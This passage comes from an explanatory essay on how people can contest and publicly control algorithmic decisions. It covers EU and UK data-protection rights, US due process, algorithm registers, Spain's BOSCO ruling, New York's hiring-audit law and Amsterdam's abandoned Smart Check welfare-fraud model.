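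Some patients also never get a decision they could appeal. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports Neprash and Barnett's comparison of the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections fell by 15 per cent in the first half of 2026, and the other services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped requesting treatments they expected the companies to refuse, and counts of denials or appeals would not include their patients.

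### Rights in Europe

European law gives individuals the most explicit rights against algorithmic decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have someone at the organisation intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

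The word "solely" is the obvious weakness, and Ofqual relied on it in 2020, when it said that its model did not make any automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part. The government dropped the model before anyone tested this argument in court.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This resembles the agent theory in Mobley's case, since both stop a supplier from shifting responsibility to a customer who nearly always follows its advice. If employers rejected a European applicant because of a supplier's score, she could use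 the same reasoning, but she would have to show that they had relied on it heavily.

In February 2025 the court decided what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to know, in plain terms, which of her data the credit firm had used and how. Giving her the formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit firm claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

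An explanation of that kind would have told Colin that he scored 5.6 and needed 6, and that he would have qualified if his rating for personal care had been 5 instead of 4. This would help if the assessor had rated his personal care wrongly. But Colin objects that the council gives too little weight to danger, and a right to an explanation gives him no power to change the weights.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part a high-risk AI system played in it. High-risk uses include recruitment, school admissions, marking, and eligibility for public benefits and healthcare. The main duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU delayed them until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different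 part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also delayed the rules that define those systems. A rejected applicant therefore probably cannot use this right in December 2026, although her rights under the GDPR still apply.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 from February 2026. The general restriction on fully automated decisions now covers only those that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate other significant decisions if it tells people, lets them object and provides a human review on request. A decision falls outside these rules only if a human has "meaningful" involvement in it, which should stop firms from relying on staff who approve decisions without examining them. But much of the protection now depends on people asking for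 it, and few do, judging by the Medicare figures.

### Due process in the United States

No general US law gives people a right to human review of an algorithmic decision. When the government makes the decision, people can rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The person must get notice of the reasons, a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who explains the outcome. The Court required the hearing beforehand because someone who has lost the money they live on cannot easily wait for an appeal.

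People can use this right to challenge the formula itself. The Houston teachers used due process to challenge scores they could not check. In 2016 a federal judge found that Idaho had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Those adults could not tell from their notices how the state had calculated their budgets. But the Constitution mainly restricts governments, so it gives Mobley no claim against Workday. Patients in private Medicare plans rely mostly on their contracts and on appeal rights in the Medicare laws.

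The Supreme Court also limited *Goldberg* six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which held that the government could stop disability benefits before a hearing. Courts now decide how much procedure is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. An agency with an accurate algorithm could use this test to argue for fewer hearings.

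The algorithm would first have to be shown to be accurate, and the judges in *Mathews* had trouble with that kind of evidence. One side said that 58.6 per cent of appealed decisions were reversed, and the other replied that only 3.3 per cent of all decisions were. The court remarked that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of such a process well. Neither figure measured how many people had wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed.

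## What an informed public needs to keep control

A successful appeal corrects one decision but leaves the rule behind it in force, so public control needs more than individual complaints. Enough people need to know that a system exists and what it trades off, someone independent needs to be able to test it, and there needs to be a way to change or stop it. Governments have tried public registers, audit laws and citizen panels, and there is now some evidence about how well they work.

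### Systems that few people have heard of

Most people in Britain do not know that public bodies use AI in welfare decisions. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 which uses of AI they had heard of. Only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit. Far more had heard of driverless cars (93 per cent), which were not yet part of everyday life, and facial recognition in policing (90 per cent). Awareness of a system seems to depend more on news coverage than on how many people it affects.

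In the same survey, 59 per cent were concerned about the use of AI to assess welfare eligibility. Only 18 per cent had heard of this use, so at least 41 per cent were concerned about something they first learned of from the questionnaire. A lack of protest about these systems is therefore poor evidence that people accept them. The share concerned had risen from 44 per cent two years earlier, though the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the two samples were not quite comparable.

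A newer poll had a similar result. Three-quarters of 1,000 UK adults could not name any way the government uses AI, according to Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds*. A company that sells automation software paid for the poll, and respondents had to name a use from memory, which is harder than recognising one on a list.

More publicity might not help much, because most people have no reason to study a system until it affects them. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that research for the UK government found the public may not actively look for information about these systems. Participants in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* thought that getting the information before or during their dealings with an algorithm mattered more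 when the stakes were high. A paragraph in a claimant's decision letter would therefore probably reach more of the people affected than a government web page. But each letter goes to one claimant and will not explain how the system treats everyone else.

### Public registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms an organisation uses, usually with a page explaining what each one is for and how it works. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and a count in 2025 found 34 in the EU, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). Researchers mainly worry about which systems get an entry, how much the entry reveals, and whether the register achieves its aims.

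Britain's register has grown quickly since the government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. It had 59 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an outside compilation, now contains 136 records from 73 public bodies. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. The commitment to publish did not cover the separate public bodies attached to departments.

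It also covered only the tools that departments had identified themselves. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the British register relies on internal norms and has no outside enforcement. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate and complete, but nobody outside checks for missing ones. New York City has a similar weakness. A state audit found in August that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State (2026)). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that count doesn't measure how many are missing.

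The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Progress has been uneven, according to a 2025 government letter published in the Officiële Bekendmakingen. Customs had published entries for all 48 of the algorithms it classed as having a significant impact, while the tax authority had published 35 entries for its 84. The benefits office, which now runs childcare benefit, was not due to finish until 2026, more than five years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government. According to a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, the ministry encourages public bodies to register their algorithms and is studying whether the law needs a stronger duty of transparency.

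The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) took a different approach and checked agencies from the outside. Its staff found 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions, then searched their websites as an interested member of the public might. They published the results in January 2026 in OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*:

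| What the agency's published information said about automated decisions | Agencies |
|---|---|
| That it used them | 4 |
| Something about them, but not whether it used them | 9 |
| Nothing | 10 |

None of the four agencies explained clearly how they used automation, and no agency had published a policy on it. The other 19 were not necessarily hiding something, because an agency may have the authority to automate and not use it. The OAIC found outside evidence of undisclosed automation at only two of them. But nobody reading the websites could tell which of the remaining 17 automated decisions.

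One regulator said on its website that it did not use AI in its decisions without human oversight. The statement may have been true, but the regulator also calculated fees with an automated system that did not count as AI. A disclosure rule that covers only AI would miss many of the systems in this dispute, including Robodebt's income averaging.

An agency can also disclose that a system exists but leave out what matters most about it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the home-care algorithm, was one of the four agencies that disclosed automation. It had a web page with basic information and brief examples, but families could not learn from it how much weight the formula gave to dementia.

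The review led to changes. According to OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30* (2026), the office added a section on automated decisions to its guidelines in July. The Attorney-General's Department told the OAIC that a separate law requires agencies to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The Department of Education asked for care over the extra administrative burden. That is a fair concern for an agency with dozens of small tools, but agencies themselves also need to know what their software decides, as the unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments showed.

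### Spain's electricity discount

In Spain, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found errors in a government program before seeing any of the code. The program, BOSCO, checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio built its own online calculator to tell people whether they were entitled to the discount. Thousands used it, and some reported that the government had refused them although the calculator said they qualified (Valdivia (2022)). Errors in how BOSCO was set up affected thousands of vulnerable people, according to *Comentario transparencia algorítmica* (2025).

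This kind of test works only when the rules are public. Civio could read the discount rules and write a second program to apply them, so any difference between the two programs had to come from a mistake in one of them. Nobody could do this for the Australian home-care tool, because the government had not published all of its equations.

Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018 to find out where the errors came from. The transparency regulator granted only part of the request, and two courts then refused access to the code. The second court relied on the protection of intellectual property (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, 2024). In September 2025 the supreme court overturned these decisions and ordered the government to hand over the code.

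In *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo started from the principle that access to public information is a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against public bodies. The government therefore could not refuse access just by naming an exception, and the court had to weigh the harm from disclosure against the public's interest in knowing. The ministry owned BOSCO and used it to apply the law, so it had little commercial interest to protect. The government also argued that publishing the code would help attackers. Civio (2025) reports that the court rejected both national security and intellectual property as absolute limits on access. Outside scrutiny can also help a government find and fix weaknesses in its software.

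*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) takes the court's reasoning further, arguing that public algorithms should be as transparent as regulations because both settle decisions in advance. The argument is persuasive for a formula like the council's. If the councillors had passed a bylaw that counted personal care at 0.6 and supervision at 0.4, they could not have kept it secret, so they should not be able to keep the same numbers secret by putting them in a program.

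But the ruling took seven years to obtain. Source code would also be less useful for a trained model, because investigators would need the fitted weights and usually the data as well. When Rotterdam agreed to show journalists the outline of its welfare fraud model, it accidentally sent the training data too. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) says this gave the journalists invaluable insight into how the model worked. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam said it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias, so in both places the first serious test came from outsiders.

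### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried to make testing routine instead of leaving it to campaigners. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

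The main calculation is simple. An auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group it selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law itself sets no minimum ratio, and the audits cover only race and sex. An audit might therefore have helped Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, with his race claim but not his age and disability claims.

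Researchers who looked at 267 employers found only 14 published audits and 12 notices to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Most of the published audits met the 0.8 standard, but the researchers suspected that employers were publishing good results and withholding bad ones. A lawyer might well advise withholding bad results, since an audit showing bias could be used in a lawsuit and publishing nothing carried less risk. If employers were doing this, the published audits would look reassuring however bad the other tools were.

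It is also hard to say how many of the silent employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by giving that role to a human manager, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool does not count, or may be ignoring the law. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem. The word "solely" creates the same weakness in European data protection law, but New York's version prevents the public, as well as the applicant, from finding anything out.

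The city's enforcement did not fill the gap. The consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors for the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). His December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and also criticised the handling of complaints (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing (comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025)). Enforcement that relies on complaints will not work when applicants do not know that software has scored them.

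The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. State bills would go further by letting applicants sue both employers and the companies that make the tools. But the law would also need a clearer test of which tools it covers, and an inspector who can ask any employer what software it uses. Otherwise, employers will keep deciding for themselves whether they have to be audited.

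### Gaming and trade secrets

Agencies that keep a rule secret often say that people would cheat if they knew it, or that a supplier owns it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows departments to withhold information for either reason.

The worry about cheating, or "gaming", is most serious for tools that look for fraud. If a model flags people who changed their bank account shortly before claiming, a fraudster who knows this will wait a few months. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a fair case for keeping such criteria confidential.

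Eligibility rules are different because people should be able to know what entitles them to help. If Colin's daughter learns that the council takes danger into account, she can tell it that he wanders at night, which it needs to know. She could also invent the wandering, but the council can ask for evidence. A useful principle in Australia's freedom of information law is that an agency may not apply an unpublished rule to someone's disadvantage if the person could lawfully have avoided that disadvantage by knowing the rule.

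When people game a published rule, changing what it measures may work better than hiding it. Until 2002, American patients in intensive care got priority for donated livers, so a hospital could move a patient up the list by moving him into intensive care. The authorities then switched to a score based mainly on blood tests. The new formula was also public, but faking a blood test is much harder than moving a patient. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), Jason Snyder found that transplant centres put fewer of these patients in intensive care after the change, and that the fall was greatest where centres competed for livers.

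Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle when a private company owns the tool, as SAS owned the model that scored Houston's teachers. A company has a real interest in keeping its methods from competitors, but a public body can deal with this before it signs a contract. In Britain, suppliers have to provide enough information for a transparency record, with exemptions for commercially sensitive details, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). A contract could also let an independent auditor test how the tool treats thousands of invented applicants, without the company having to publish its code. Some suppliers might charge more or refuse to bid on these terms, and the public body would then have to decide whether to buy a tool that nobody could test.

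Neither objection is a good reason to hide how well a tool works. The Department for Work and Pensions could keep its fraud criteria secret and still publish how many of the selected claims were correct, broken down by age, sex and disability. The public could then see which groups the false alarms affect most, and the figures would be of very little use to fraudsters.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

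Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud model that met every reasonable demand, then abandoned it. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance to decide which ones needed investigating. The city reported in the national Algoritmeregister that the model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and that an employee checked its results.

City staff presented the plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. Its members persuaded the staff to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age, but their more basic objection was to scoring applicants at all. In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the method disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

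The developers tested the model for bias before using it and found that it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds too often. They corrected this by reweighting the past cases the model learned from, so that some counted more than others. They mainly wanted wrongful flags to fall evenly across groups, but there are other definitions of fairness, and these definitions can conflict.

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group, 100 applications have a real problem, and in the second group 50 do. Suppose a model finds 60 per cent of the real problems in each group. The developers could then aim for either of two kinds of equality:

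| Aim | Honest applicants wrongly flagged: first group | Second group | Flags that are right: first group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants run the same risk | 10% | 10% | 40% | 24% |
| A flag is equally reliable in both groups | 10% | 4.7% | 40% | 40% |

With the first aim, most investigations of people in the second group will find nothing wrong. With the second, honest people in the first group are about twice as likely to be investigated as honest people in the second group. Technical work cannot remove this conflict as long as the groups have different rates of real problems and the model makes mistakes. Choosing between the two aims is as much a moral decision as choosing the council's 0.6, and the people who might be flagged have a stake in it.

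From April to July 2023, the city tried the revised model on about 1,600 real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens too often, the reverse of the original problem. In a trial of that size, only a few people in each group would have been wrongly flagged, so chance may explain part of the change. But the model also sent more applicants for investigation than caseworkers did, and it was no better at finding the ones with real problems. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city concluded the model was neither fair nor effective.

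The alderman in charge of welfare decided to end the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, two parties on the city council asked for a technical session on how the model worked and had performed, and on 17 April 2024 the council agreed to stop the project. The city later gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants, so outsiders could check the evaluation too.

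This is the best example here of public control working. The city measured the harm during a short trial, and elected politicians could see the results and reject the system. Smart Check also did far less damage than the Dutch childcare benefits system. But the people most affected had asked the city to stop two years earlier, and they could only advise. The city stopped because the model failed its tests. If it had passed, the city would still have needed to answer the objection that scoring applicants was disproportionate.

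Ending the project also left the selection to caseworkers, who may be biased as well. The city could check by testing their decisions in the same way.

### Turning people's preferences into weights

Members of the public can also help to write a decision rule, even if they have never thought about weights. One method is to ask them to choose between pairs of cases, and then to work out which weights would explain their choices.

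Suppose the council tries this with a resident. She first puts Ruth ahead of Colin, which means that w, the weight she gives to personal care, is above 0.5. She then has to choose between a man who rates 5 for personal care and 8 for supervision and a woman who rates 9 and 3. Their scores are:

man: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

woman: 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

She chooses the man, so 8 − 3w must be larger than 3 + 6w, which means w is below about 0.56. Her two answers put her weight between 0.50 and 0.56, which excludes the council's 0.6. People contradict themselves when they answer dozens of these questions, so the software looks for the weights that make their full set of answers most likely.

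Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used this method in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Its volunteers take surplus food from businesses to organisations that serve people in need, and someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software then modelled each participant's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and choose whichever version represented them better.

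Each participant's model stays separate and ranks the possible recipients of each new donation. Recipients get more points the higher each model ranks them, and those with the most points go to the top of a list, from which a member of staff chooses. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and they gave the most weight to the charity's staff. Lee and colleagues reported that the algorithm improved the distribution of food, and that the process revealed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making these decisions.

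This approach suits the council's problem fairly well, since Ruth's and Colin's families could help set the weights before anyone applied the formula. But participants can only weigh the features that the designers offer them. If the designers leave out wandering at night, the formula will give it no weight, however participants answer. Someone also has to choose the participants, and an unpopular group could get less help because the majority prefers that.

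WeBuildAI also had an advantage over Smart Check because everyone involved agreed on its purpose. The participants all wanted to give away food but disagreed about who should get it first. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to scoring applicants for fraud at all, and no choice of weights could have met that objection. Asking people to help design a system gives them control only if they can also reject it.

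### What voters can do and what they need others to do

Ordinary people seem able to judge these trade-offs when they have time and information. The Centre for Collective Intelligence, part of the charity Nesta, held workshops on Magic Notes, an AI tool that writes up social workers' meetings. After discussing the evidence, 74 per cent of participants thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). Magic Notes does not decide who gets care, so the question was easier than most in this dispute. In a related survey, 52 per cent wanted the government to consult the public before introducing AI in public services, and only one in five would leave the decision to experts.

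It would help if more people understood that every score contains choices about what to count and how much, that a more accurate system can still be unfair to some people, and that the number of successful appeals doesn't measure the number of mistakes. A voter who knows these things can ask her councillor who chose the 0.6 and what would happen if it were 0.5, without needing to know much about computers or read code.

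But general education would not have helped a job applicant in New York find out that software had rejected her, or a Spanish pensioner find the fault in BOSCO. Those tasks took trained people with time and legal rights. Civio needed programmers, lawyers and a freedom of information law, and the journalists in Rotterdam and Amsterdam needed the cities' records. The comptroller needed the power to audit the city to show that it was missing violations. These specialists also answer Danaher's worry about algocracy, as long as they can still understand the systems.

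The public still has to give auditors and ombudsmen their powers and make politicians act on what they find. DiNapoli can criticise the city's enforcement but cannot fine an employer, and the Australian Ombudsman can only recommend changes. Public awareness matters most here, because voters can make it harder for a government to ignore findings they have heard about.

Legislators can change a rule directly only if they have kept the power to do so. Australia's parliament cannot disallow the disability agency's decision trees. If a charity notices that a cost ceiling in one of them is too low for people who need a particular wheelchair, it will have a week to object before the chief executive makes the tree. After that, the charity would have to persuade the agency to replace the tree or parliament to pass a new law.
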